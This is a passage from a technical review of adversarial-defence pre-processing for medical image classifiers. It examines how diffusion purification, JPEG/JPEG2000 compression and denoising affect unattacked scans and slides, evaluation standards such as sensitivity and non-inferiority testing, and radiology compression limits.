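The 49.50% figure is for pFedDef, a rival system that combines federated learning with adversarial training. The gap between 49.50% and 87.33% is therefore a difference between two systems, and the improvement over an undefended model could be larger or smaller.

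It is also unclear how much of the 87.33% came from purification. If every scan in the attacked test set carried a perturbation and the software purified only the top 18%, the other 82% reached the classifier with the perturbation intact. The purified scans could then contribute at most 18 of the 87 percentage points. Either the classifier resisted most of the attacks without purification, or the test applied the 18% rule in some other way. Testing the same classifier with the purifier switched off would show how much purification contributed.

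The attack was PGD with seven steps and a budget of 0.015, or almost 4/255. The attacker knew all the classifier's weights, but the attack formula takes gradients only through the classifier, not through the detector or the purifier. Karami and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. An adaptive attacker could succeed either by keeping the detector's score low enough to avoid purification or by finding a perturbation that still works after purification.

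Similar defences now exist for vision-language models, which interpret an image together with text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, names CoDefend as the main diffusion-based example and notes that no published adaptive attack has broken it. The survey calls this a research gap, so CoDefend may be unbroken for lack of attempts.

### Scans unlike the purifier's training images

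A diffusion purifier moves every image towards the kind of image it was trained on. Chen and Lu (2025) argue in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* that this can spoil an unfamiliar image that would otherwise have been classified correctly. Developers often train classifiers on images with altered colours and angles so that they learn to ignore such differences. They usually avoid these alterations when training a diffusion model, because the model would then generate unnatural images. The classifier can therefore handle a wider range of images than the purifier.

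Clean accuracy does not reveal this problem if the test images come from the same collection as the purifier's training images. To look for it, Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of 20 other photographs. They compared three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, with a masked autoencoder they had trained to turn attacked images into clean ones. Recolouring lowered accuracy about twice as much with the diffusion purifiers as with the autoencoder. Nie and colleagues had themselves listed sensitivity to colour as a limitation of DiffPure.

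The diffusion purifiers also changed ordinary photographs more than the autoencoder did. Chen and Lu measured the similarity between images before and after purification by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which was 25.5 decibels for DiffPure and 34.8 for the autoencoder. These ratios correspond to typical changes of about 14 and 5 grey levels per pixel. DiffPure therefore changed the images considerably more than the perturbation of a few grey levels it was removing, although its changes were not chosen to mislead the classifier.

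Another of their experiments gave a less clear result. They used a DiffPure model trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, to purify images from CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 69.00%, compared with 89.45% for a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself, but clean accuracy was higher, at 94.50% instead of 89.58%. Training a purifier on a different collection therefore does not always reduce accuracy on clean images.

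All of these tests used everyday photographs and non-adaptive attacks, so they do not measure how large the effect is in medical images. Comparable differences are common in medical images because laboratories stain tissue in slightly different shades and scanners from different manufacturers produce different contrast and texture. A rare disease may also be missing from the purifier's training scans, and a diffusion model, like a GAN, could then replace it with typical anatomy.

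## What it means to leave a clean diagnosis unharmed

Almost every scan that passes through a pre-processing defence will be unattacked. Most studies of these defences use clean accuracy to measure the harm to such scans. That is only one of several possible standards, and a filter can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged while causing the model to miss many more cancers.

### Seven standards applied to one example

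Suppose a hospital tests a filter on 1,000 images, of which 50 show cancer. Without the filter, the model detects 45 of the 50 cancers and correctly clears 855 of the other 950 images. With the filter, it detects 40 cancers and still clears 855 images. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.5%, but sensitivity, the share of cancers the model detects, falls from 90% to 80%, and missed cancers double from five to ten.

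| Standard | What must stay the same | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Viewers cannot tell the filtered image from the original | Could pass |
| Similarity | A numerical score of likeness stays above a set value | Could pass |
| Average accuracy | The share of all images that the model diagnoses correctly | 90.0% falls to 89.5% |
| Sensitivity for each finding | The share of patients with that finding whom the model identifies | 90% falls to 80% |
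| Individual diagnoses | Every image gets the same diagnosis with and without the filter | At least five change |
| Calibration | Of the images that the model scores at 30%, about 30% show cancer | Depends on the scores |
| Human reading | Radiologists find as many cancers in the filtered images | Needs a separate test |

Accuracy changes so little because 95% of the images show no cancer. If the filter also removed ten false alarms, accuracy would rise to 90.5% even though the model missed five more cancers. Averaging over several findings can hide a loss in the same way. If a model looks for 14 findings and its sensitivity for nodules falls by 14 percentage points, its average sensitivity falls by only one point.

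Requiring every diagnosis to stay the same is much stricter. Suppose the filter also caused ten new false alarms among the cancer-free images and corrected ten existing ones. Accuracy would still be 89.5%, but 25 patients would get a different diagnosis. This standard also counts corrections as failures, so it is more useful as a measure of how much the filter interferes than as a rule. A randomised defence may not meet it even when compared with itself, because two runs can give the same scan different diagnoses.

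Calibration matters if doctors use the model's scores as probabilities. If 50 of 1,000 images show cancer and the scores average 5% without the filter, they predict the correct number of cancers. If the filter lowers the average to 4%, they predict only 40. The area under the ROC curve may not reveal this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A filter that lowered every score by a fifth would leave the order unchanged, but the scores of some cancers would drop below the decision threshold. The hospital could correct this by lowering the threshold, if the vendor allows it.

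### Why similar images are not enough

An adversarial perturbation can change the diagnosis even when the image looks unchanged and scores as similar to the original. A filter that makes only invisible changes could therefore also alter the diagnosis, though by accident.

The usual similarity scores have the same weakness. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared difference between the two images averaged over all pixels:

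$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right).$$

Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 scan by 2 grey levels gives a PSNR of 42.1 decibels. If a filter instead erases a 314-pixel nodule that is 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, and leaves the rest of the scan unchanged, the PSNR is 50.2 decibels. The image without the nodule scores higher because the error is confined to 0.6% of the pixels.

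The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows $a$ and $b$ at the same position in the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1. SSIM is more sensitive than PSNR to lost structure, but the software usually averages it over all the windows, only a few of which contain the nodule.

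Radiologists' judgements confirm that PSNR and SSIM are unreliable. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) degraded chest X-rays in controlled ways and asked experts to rate their diagnostic quality, and the two scores often disagreed with the ratings. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024) notes that most developers of image enhancement still rely on PSNR and SSIM because reader studies are slow and expensive. It also cites evidence that other measures, such as visual information fidelity, match readers' ratings better.

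In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the image that scored better was missing a lesion. They added a simulated lesion to a brain MRI scan and reconstructed the image from reduced amounts of data. A neural network's image, made from an eighth of the data, had lower pixel error but lost the lesion, while a conventional method working from a quarter of the data kept it.

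Visible changes need not harm a diagnosis. The European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011) distinguishes "visually lossless" compression, which viewers cannot notice, from "diagnostically lossless" compression, which does not affect diagnostic performance. For some tasks, radiologists do as well on visibly degraded images as on the originals. The paper also warns that visually lossless compression may not be safe for difficult tasks that depend on faint contrast, fine detail or texture.

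### Whether filtering can add diagnostic information

Filtering an image before diagnosis removes noise, but the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, limits how much this can help when there is no attack. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves a version of the inequality for classification, which rests on two premises.

1. The filter receives the image and nothing else about the patient. Its output $z$ can therefore depend on the true diagnosis $y$ only through the image $x$. This is also true of a trained denoiser, because its developer fixed the weights before the patient's scan arrived.
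2. The reader is ideal. It knows the true probability of each diagnosis for every possible image and always chooses the most probable one.

An ideal reader with the original image could run the filter itself and then give whatever answer an ideal reader of the filtered image would give. It would then make exactly as many errors as that reader. Because it always uses the best available strategy, it cannot make more errors than this. Writing $c^*$ for the ideal reader of each kind of image,

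$$P\big(c^*(x) \neq y\big) \le P\big(c^*(z) \neq y\big).$$

An ideal reader's error rate can be the same with and without a filter. Lossless compression discards nothing, and a filter could in principle discard only what is irrelevant to the diagnosis. So although no filter can help an ideal reader, some may do no harm.

A trained denoiser has learned from thousands of other scans, but that knowledge describes patients in general, and an ideal reader already has it. As Delfino and colleagues put it, AI cannot add information about the individual patient to an image.

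A stronger reply is that the second premise is false for real models. They learn from limited data and may treat chance patterns in the training images as signs of disease. Turgeman and Tirer analyse a simple case in which each image is a list of $d$ numbers with random noise. The classifier averages $N$ training images from each of two classes and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. For large $d$, its error rate is approximately

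$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right),$$

where $S$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Their processing step reduces $d$ without reducing $S$. The table shows what the formula gives for $S = 2.25$ when processing reduces $d$ from 2,000 to 1,000.

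| Training images per class | Error without processing | Error with processing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| 5,000 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

With 100 images per class, the classifier's averages contain small errors in all 2,000 numbers, and together these errors cause classification mistakes. Removing 1,000 numbers that are irrelevant to the diagnosis also removes their errors. With unlimited training data, the averages contain no errors, so the classifier is already ideal and removing numbers doesn't improve it. Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they put a denoiser in front of ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. The benefit was largest for training sets of intermediate size and shrank as the sets grew larger.

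A hospital should not expect the same benefit from a pre-processing defence. Turgeman and Tirer trained a new classifier on the processed images, whereas such a defence usually feeds filtered images to a model trained on unfiltered ones. They point out that processing can help a fixed model if it makes new images more like the training images. However, filtering a clean scan will often make it less like the training images. Their processing step is also designed to preserve the difference between the classes, which a blur or a JPEG encoder may remove.

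Both effects appear in simulated medical images. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) generated noisy images resembling nuclear medicine scans and placed a faint spot in half of them. They then measured how well several computer observers could tell whether the spot was present, before and after denoising. One observer was a ten-layer neural network that approximated the ideal reader.

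As Li and colleagues increased the depth of the denoising network from 3 layers to 13, the pixel error fell from 13.1 to 11.5 and SSIM rose from 0.937 to 0.954, but the ten-layer observer network became worse at finding the spot. Detection fell most for small spots and did not fall significantly for the largest. Li and colleagues explain that squared error treats every pixel equally, so a small spot contributes little to the denoiser's training. Denoising did help in one combination, when both the denoiser and the observer were shallow networks. A filter may therefore help a weak model but harm a stronger one, so a hospital may need to retest the filter when the vendor improves the model.

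### How to show that a filter is harmless

The most efficient test is a paired comparison, in which the model diagnoses the same images with and without the filter. Only images whose result changes provide evidence of a difference. In the example, five cancers change from detected to missed and none change the other way. If the filter were equally likely to cause either change, all five would go in the same direction 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. A paper could therefore report "no significant difference" even though the number of missed cancers had doubled.

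The European Society of Radiology warns against treating a non-significant difference as proof of safety, because the study may have been too small to detect a harmful difference. Non-inferiority testing avoids this mistake. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and a small study tends not to provide enough evidence to reject it. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that researchers in a non-inferiority trial instead start from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least a set margin $\Delta$, and must find enough evidence to reject it.

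Let $b$ be the number of cancers that the model detects only without the filter, $c$ the number it detects only with the filter, and $n$ the total number of cancers. The filter passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss of sensitivity is below the margin:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} + 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} < \Delta .$$

Suppose that filtering the images makes the model miss two of the 50 cancers it had detected and detect two others it had missed. The measured loss is zero, but the upper confidence limit on the loss is 7.8 percentage points, so the filter fails if the largest acceptable loss is 5 points. The test set contains too few cancers to show that the filter is safe.

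*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the test clears. The researchers set the margin in advance, so they could not pick one just wide enough to pass after seeing the results. Its size is also a value judgement, since it allows the test to miss up to 50 more of every 1,000 cancers. A smaller margin may be appropriate for a filter that protects against an attack nobody has yet documented in a working hospital.

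Smaller margins require far more patients. Assume that a filter changes the result for 10% of cancers, half in each direction, so that it causes no overall loss. To have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, a study needs about 314 cancers. At 50 cancers per 1,000 images, that means about 6,300 images. With a margin of 2 points, it needs nearly 2,000 cancers and about 39,000 images.

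Research on these defences often uses much smaller test sets, such as the 240 retinal photographs on which Dong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71.3%. The 95% interval for that accuracy is

$$71.3\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.713 \times 0.287}{240}} \approx 71.3\% \pm 5.7\% ,$$

or roughly 66% to 77%. If a paper gave only this figure and a similar one for filtered images, readers could not exclude a loss of several percentage points. Pairing would help a great deal. If the filter spoiled six diagnoses and corrected six, the interval for the change in accuracy would be about plus or minus 2.8 points. The interval for sensitivity would be wider because it depends only on the photographs that show disease. Even if no diagnosis changed in 240 images, the true rate of change could be as high as 1.2%.

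Small test sets are common in medical imaging. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found a median of 500 test images in classification studies and 62 in segmentation studies, and concluded that these samples are often too small to support claims that one method outperforms another. It also criticises researchers who try many models on the same test images and report the best. Someone tuning a filter can make the same mistake by trying ten strengths on the test set and reporting the least harmful. The developer should use separate images to choose the strength.

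Overall sensitivity can still hide a large loss in one group of cancers. Suppose ten of the 50 cancers in the example are small, and the unfiltered model detects seven of these and 38 of the 40 larger ones. If all five additional misses are small cancers, sensitivity falls from 70% to 20% for small cancers but stays at 95% for larger ones. Researchers should therefore report results by lesion size. They should also report them by scanner, because a filter that suits a noisy machine may remove real detail from the images of a quieter one.

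Ordinary samples contain few small cancers, so a study may have to add difficult cases. The European Society of Radiology calls a test set of only difficult cases a "stress" set and one with the usual mix of patients a "field" set. A stress set is better at revealing lost detail, but a field set is needed to estimate how often that loss would affect patients. Results for one sign of disease may not apply to another. For example, a filter that preserves large breast masses could still erase microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium).

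The source of the correct answers also matters. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from the images alone, and separately label the written reports of the same examinations. Switching from one set of labels to the other changed which diagnostic models ranked best. The choice of labels could affect a comparison between filters just as much.

Regulatory clearance does not replace these tests. Delfino and colleagues explain that many imaging products reach the US market for general use, without evidence on each diagnostic task. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a cleared denoiser is safe to use on images that its cancer detector will read.

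### Who receives the filtered image

A hospital can send the filtered copy only to the model and keep the original for the radiologist and the archive. If the filter hides a small cancer from the model, the radiologist can still find it. This protection is weaker if the radiologist relies on the model's negative result, and it disappears if nobody looks at the original.

A filter does not protect radiologists, because an imperceptible perturbation is not meant to mislead them, so giving them the filtered copy only adds a risk. Delfino and colleagues cite a CT study by Jensen and colleagues that measured this kind of risk. Three readers looked for liver metastases in standard scans and in lower-dose scans reconstructed with an AI method. They rated the AI images slightly higher for quality (3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4) but found only 136 of 161 metastases in them, compared with 159 in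 the standard scans. The study changed both the radiation dose and the reconstruction method, so it does not show how much of the loss each one caused.

An obviously poor image gives the reader a reason to be careful. In the brain MRI example, the neural network's reconstruction and the conventional reconstruction from an eighth of the data both lost the lesion, but the conventional one looked obviously bad. The neural network's image looked good enough for diagnosis, so a radiologist who did not know that software had altered it would have less reason to doubt it.

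Replacing the archived original with a filtered copy does more lasting damage. Doctors compare new scans with old ones, and a later model might find something in the original that the filter had removed. Compressing an image again with different settings can also degrade it more than compressing it once. The European Society of Radiology describes an unresolved debate over whether the original or the compressed copy is legally relevant, and asks vendors to record any lossy compression in the image file. Keeping only filtered copies would also make an attack harder to investigate, since the filter may have removed the perturbation that would prove it.

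## Effects of compression and denoising on unattacked scans and slides

Hospitals have long had reasons unrelated to security for compressing images. Scanners produce more data every year, archives have to keep it, and some clinics send images over slow connections. Radiologists and pathologists have therefore measured how far they can compress an image before readers notice a change or miss a finding, and researchers have run similar tests on diagnostic models. Their results give an independent estimate of how much a pre-processing defence impairs diagnosis from unattacked images.

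### Compression ratios that radiologists accept

Guidance for hospitals usually gives limits as compression ratios. At 10:1, a file is a tenth of its uncompressed size. Lossless compression typically reaches 2:1 or 3:1, according to the European Society of Radiology, so lossy compression at 10:1 makes a file only about three to five times smaller than lossless compression would.

The Canadian Association of Radiologists based its compression limits on a large reader study. AuntMinnie's *Canadian research finds no loss with lossy compression* reported that more than 100 readers from across the country took part, using their everyday workstations. The images came from plain radiography, CT, ultrasound, MRI and nuclear medicine. The study found no difference in diagnostic accuracy at low compression ratios. Koff notes in *Evaluation of Irreversible Compression Ratios for Medical Images Thin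 Slice CT* that CT of the nervous system and CT of the body were exceptions, with lower ratings for image quality.

The British limits came from a review of earlier studies, and the German ones from a consensus conference. The European Society of Radiology set the three countries' figures side by side without adding limits of its own. The table gives the highest ratio each country accepted for some common examinations.

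| Examination | UK | Canada, JPEG | Canada, JPEG2000 | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Skeletal X-ray | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Mammogram | 20 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| CT of the head | 5 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| CT of the chest or skeleton | 5 | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| MRI | 5 | 24 | 24 | 7 |

All three countries allow less compression for CT of the head than for X-rays. A likely reason is that grey and white matter differ only slightly in brightness, so radiologists stretch the contrast to tell them apart, which also magnifies compression errors. The limits differ most for MRI, where the Canadian limit is almost five times the British one. In *Lossy Image Compression in a Preclinical Multimodal Imaging Study*, three radiologists assessed compressed brain MRI. There were no significant differences at 20:1, and only one radiologist showed a significant difference at 40:1. This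 result favours the Canadian limit, but three readers are too few to settle the matter.

A compression ratio is also a poor measure of damage. If half of a mammogram shows empty air, which takes almost no space to encode, a ratio of 25:1 for the whole file is about 12.5:1 within the breast. A larger breast that filled the frame would lose more detail at the same ratio. Noise has a similar effect because encoding it takes up part of the file. Readers have noticed differences in thin-slice CT, which tends to be noisy, at ratios between 8:1 and 16:1.

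The European Society of Radiology warns that a compression ratio with no noticeable effect on average, across a mixture of cases and readers, could still cause an inexperienced reader to miss a difficult finding. It suggests using less compression, or none, for such high-risk tasks.

### The US rule on mammograms

The US FDA is stricter about mammograms than the three radiology bodies. Its August 2024 guidance says that facilities may not store or transfer digital mammograms with lossy compression, because the images would no longer be in their "original mammographic modality". The regulation itself (eCFR's *Quality standards*, as of July 2026) does not mention lossy compression. It requires facilities to keep the original mammograms in the modality that produced them for at least five years, or ten if the patient has no further mammograms there. The prohibition is therefore the FDA's interpretation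 of the regulation, in guidance it labels nonbinding.

Neither text discusses a temporary copy that only software reads. A hospital that kept the original and compressed a copy for its cancer detector would still meet the storage requirement. But if the detector ran on another company's server, sending it a compressed copy might count as a transfer.

### Diagnostic models on compressed scans

Compression limits set for human readers do not necessarily apply to software. *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications* notes that the Canadian standard excludes computer-aided diagnosis. In 2011, the European Society of Radiology reported preliminary signs that compression could significantly affect such programs. The SSK, Germany's radiation protection commission, cites studies in which 48:1 compression, six times the German limit for chest CT, did not affect the nodule volumes measured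 by programs that detect lung nodules on CT. The SSK calls these results controversial and kept to a more cautious recommendation.

Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test on mammograms in *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*. They collected 9,111 images from one Korean cancer centre, about a fifth of them from malignant cases, and compressed the images with JPEG2000 at ten ratios, from 15:1 to 11,000:1. They trained a small network on the uncompressed images and another at each ratio, then tested each one at the other ratios. The table gives some of the resulting areas under the ROC curve.

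| Training images | Tested uncompressed | Tested at 1,000:1 | Tested at 5,000:1 | Tested at 10,000:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 5,000:1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 10,000:1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The network trained on uncompressed images performed as well on images compressed 1,000:1 as on the originals. Its performance began to fall at 5,000:1, but training on images compressed at that ratio prevented this drop. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when cancers are rare, fell more steeply, from 0.75 at 1,000:1 to 0.68 at 5,000:1 and 0.40 at 10,000:1.

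These ratios are far higher than a radiologist would accept. A mammogram of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels at 16 bits is 24 megabytes, and compressing it at 5,000:1 leaves less than 5 kilobytes. A file that small cannot preserve scattered microcalcifications, so the network was evidently relying on broad features such as masses and the overall pattern of the breast. The result shows that compression does little harm to a model that does not use fine detail, but it is much weaker evidence about a better model that finds early cancers by their calcifications.

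Jo and colleagues also trained a deeper network, ResNet-18, whose area under the ROC curve was 0.80 on uncompressed images, 0.84 at 15:1 compression and 0.80 at 20:1. Compression at 15:1 is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the differences probably reflect chance variation between training runs. Variation of this size could easily hide a loss of 0.01 or 0.02 from compression when separately trained models are compared.

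### What compression can remove from a slide

Pathologists rely on much finer detail than most radiologists. At 40× magnification, a pixel covers about 0.25 micrometres of tissue. An 8-micrometre nucleus spans 32 pixels, but a clump of chromatin (the DNA and protein inside the nucleus) may span only two or three. The texture of the chromatin helps to distinguish malignant cells from benign ones. Pathologists also count mitoses (dividing cells), which they distinguish from dying cells partly by the ragged outline of the chromosomes. Blurring that outline could change the count and therefore the tumour's grade.

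JPEG compression can also affect a slide's colours. The standard stains turn nuclei blue or purple and most of the surrounding tissue pink. JPEG usually halves the resolution of the colour channels, so at 40× magnification the finest colour detail covers about half a micrometre instead of a quarter. Coarse rounding of the colour coefficients can also shift the shade of a faintly stained structure.

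Most pathology departments already use lossy compression. *Learned Image Compression and Restoration for Digital Pathology* (2025) notes that most manufacturers of slide scanners still rely on JPEG and some use JPEG2000. Departments compress slides because the files are so large. According to *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images* (2026), JPEG can reduce a slide from over 50 gigabytes to about 5 with little visible loss.

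Pathologists seem to tolerate compressed slides well. *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* (Ji, Yook and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which diagnostic accuracy did not drop significantly at compression ratios of 20:1 for stomach biopsies and 32:1 for breast biopsies. In a randomised trial, JPEG compression that reduced file sizes by about 90% had no significant effect on accuracy or confidence.

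### Diagnostic models on compressed slides

Ji and colleagues tested whether models tolerate compression equally well. They used 86 slides of lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, on which four pathologists had outlined the tumour. They cut each slide into tiles at 20× magnification, trained four networks to outline the tumour using only losslessly stored tiles, and then tested the networks on tiles compressed with JPEG2000. The table gives Dice scores for three of the networks. The first two use convolutional layers, and SegFormer is a Transformer.

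| Compression ratio | MobileNetV3 | ResNet-50 | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.821 |
| 5:1 | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.818 |
| 10:1 | 0.811 | 0.757 | 0.800 |
| 15:1 | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| 20:1 | 0.790 | 0.724 | 0.739 |
| 80:1 | 0.749 | 0.546 | 0.546 |

Compression at 5:1 made almost no difference. Ji and colleagues describe performance as stable up to 10:1, but at that ratio all four networks had already lost between 0.011 and 0.021 in Dice score. SegFormer was nearly as good as MobileNetV3 on lossless tiles, yet lost more than twice as much at 20:1. A hospital therefore cannot choose a safe ratio from tests on a different network. Predictions of the tumour's edge also became less certain before the Dice score fell substantially, so early damage may not show in the score alone.

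An earlier study found greater tolerance. Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi (2020), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*, trained networks on high-quality images for three tasks and compressed only the test images:

- **Outlining nuclei in breast cancer:** the F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.80 when JPEG2000 reduced files to 3% of their original size, or about 33:1.
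- **Outlining breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes:** the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.81 to 0.79 at 25:1.
- **Detecting lymphocytes, a type of immune cell:** performance fell by less than 0.5% at 20:1.

Several differences between the studies may explain the gap. Chen and colleagues ran two of their networks at 5× and 10× magnification, where each pixel averages a larger area and much of the fine detail is already lost. They also found that images with large uniform areas could withstand higher compression ratios, whereas Ji and colleagues discarded tiles that were mostly background. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that files can shrink by 85% (about 7:1) while the networks keep 95% of their performance.

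Measurements of nuclei could be unreliable even when the outlines were good. Chen and colleagues calculated 77 statistics from the outlined nuclei, including their size, shape and arrangement, which researchers use to predict how a disease will develop. These statistics became significantly less reliable once the peak signal-to-noise ratio dropped below 40 decibels, a typical change of only 2.6 grey levels per pixel. Three pathologists, each assigned to one task, were willing to outline nuclei or identify lymphocytes down to 30 decibels and to outline metastases down to 22. They judged their own comfort on ten images at each level, which is weaker evidence than measuring their accuracy.

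*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* used JPEG quality 80, the setting on many scanners, as its baseline and set the F1 score there to 1. A tumour-detection model's score fell slightly at quality 75, stayed above 0.95 down to quality 15 and dropped suddenly below that.

Many of these "uncompressed" baselines used images that were already compressed. The scanner had saved Chen and colleagues' images for the nuclei and lymphocyte tasks at JPEG quality 70, so their experiments on those tasks measured the effect of a second compression. This second compression appears less harmful than the first because the scanner had already removed some of the detail that compression discards.

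A second pass of compression still changes the image if its settings differ from the first. Suppose a scanner saves a slide at quality 80 and a defence compresses it again at quality 75, with the blocks aligned. For the fine pattern (4,4), the stored coefficients are multiples of 27 and the new ones must be multiples of 34. A coefficient of 27 becomes 34, while one of 81 becomes 68, so some real textures gain contrast and others lose it.

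### When a cleaner image hides a small signal

Denoising can improve an image's quality score and hide a lesion at the same time. Consider a flat area of a scan in which the noise has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, with one bright speck that covers a single pixel and stands 40 levels above its surroundings. A Gaussian filter with $\sigma = 1$ has these effects:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
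|---|---|---|
| Noise (grey levels) | 10 | 2.8 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of the flat area (PSNR, decibels) | 28 | 39 |
| Height of the speck (grey levels) | 40 | 6.4 |
| Height of the speck relative to the noise | 4.0 | 2.3 |

The PSNR rises by 11 decibels because filtering brings almost every pixel closer to its noise-free value. The filter weakens the speck more than the noise because it gives the speck's pixel a weight of only 16%. In a 224 by 224 scan, noise alone would make one or two pixels brighter than the speck before filtering and about 600 afterwards.

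A larger spot can benefit from the same filter. If the spot is 3 pixels square and 20 levels brighter than its surroundings, the filter raises the contrast at its centre from 2 to about 5.5 times the noise. This helps only an observer who judges pixels one at a time, because one who combined neighbouring pixels could have found the spot without the filter. The example fits Li and colleagues' results on simulated nuclear medicine scans.

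Trained denoisers do not blur every pixel in the same way, but they can still lose small structures, as the missed metastases in Jensen and colleagues' low-dose CT study suggest. They can also add structure that was not there. In fluorescence microscopy, a dim structure may send only a few photons to each pixel, so a row of separate dots and a continuous thread can produce almost identical noisy images. A network trained mostly on threads will tend to draw a thread. Ankile and colleagues' purified lymph-node slide also had altered details, although clean accuracy stayed high.

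Simple blurring was surprisingly harmful in the slide stress test. With a 3-pixel Gaussian window, which pathologists still considered tolerable, the model missed 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches, or about 5%. With a 1-pixel window, it missed 372. A 1-pixel window should leave an image unchanged, so the model may miss those 372 even without blur. In that case, the 3-pixel blur would have caused about 2,100 additional misses.

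The same model withstood JPEG at quality 15, probably because JPEG preserves strong detail that a blur weakens. At that quality, JPEG discards a (4,4) pattern fainter than about 14 grey levels but keeps a stronger one, such as the edge of a dark nucleus. A blur weakens both by the same proportion. This explanation fits the earlier finding on wrist radiographs, where blurring also did more harm than JPEG.

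Compression can help readers by smoothing out noise. The European Society of Radiology recommends treating smoothing separately from compression and applying it routinely if it is useful. Similarly, if a defensive filter raises accuracy on unattacked images, a developer should check whether ordinary noise reduction would do the same before crediting the defence.

### Safe strengths and defensive strengths

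Defence papers describe processing strength as a quality setting, a blur width or an amount of noise, while hospital guidance uses compression ratios. The typical change per pixel allows a rough comparison between them. The table converts PSNR values into grey levels. Its figure for rounding to 3 bits is based on evenly spread pixel values.

| Change to the image | Typical change per pixel (grey levels) |
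|---|---|
| Perturbation that uses its full budget of 2/255 | 2 |
| Level beyond which nuclear measurements became unreliable | 2.6 |
| JPEG2000 at 10:1 on lung-cancer tiles | Up to 5.7 |
| Limit that a pathologist accepted for outlining nuclei | 8 |
| Rounding to 3 bits, as Guo and colleagues did | 9 |
| DiffPure on everyday photographs | 14 |

The scale is crude, since a small average change can hide the complete loss of one lesion, but it shows how little a defence can alter an image before damaging useful information. Nuclear measurements became unreliable after changes only slightly larger than the perturbation. The defences at the bottom of the table alter an image several times more than that, and more than JPEG2000 does at the compression ratio where tumour outlines began to deteriorate.

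The overlap between routine compression and defence is clearest for JPEG. Many scanners save slides at qualities of 70 to 80, and a defence at quality 75 can remove some fine perturbations with very little loss of accuracy in the tumour model. *Shield* can compress more heavily, choosing among qualities of 20, 40, 60 and 80. The lowest three are below the quality at which the tumour model began to lose accuracy, but all four are above the quality at which it failed.

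For JPEG2000, the compression rates that defend against attacks may be further from those that preserve accuracy on unattacked images. It worked best as a defence at high compression rates, but the lung-cancer networks had already lost accuracy at 10:1. X-rays might tolerate more compression, since radiology limits are 15:1 to 30:1. However, those limits describe what human readers tolerate, and a model trained on uncompressed images could start to fail at lower ratios.

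The blur strengths used as defences overlap least with those that are safe for unattacked images on slides. A blur with a 3-pixel window made the pathology model miss about 5% of tumour patches. If its weights do not increase away from the centre, such a blur has a standard deviation of at most 0.82 pixels, which is milder than the thyroid ultrasound defence, a blur with $\sigma = 1$ followed by a median filter. Ultrasound images have coarser texture and may tolerate more blurring. On chest X-rays, Rao and colleagues' filter sharply reduced the classifier's performance even without an attack, so it was clearly outside the safe range.

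The resolution at which a hospital compresses or denoises an image affects both safety and protection against attacks. Radiology's compression limits refer to full-size images, whereas many defences process the small copy that enters the network. If software compresses a retinal photograph 2,240 pixels wide and then shrinks it to 224, each final pixel averages 100 original ones, so most fine compression errors cancel. If the software shrinks the photograph first, the same compression acts directly on the few pixels that still represent a small lesion.

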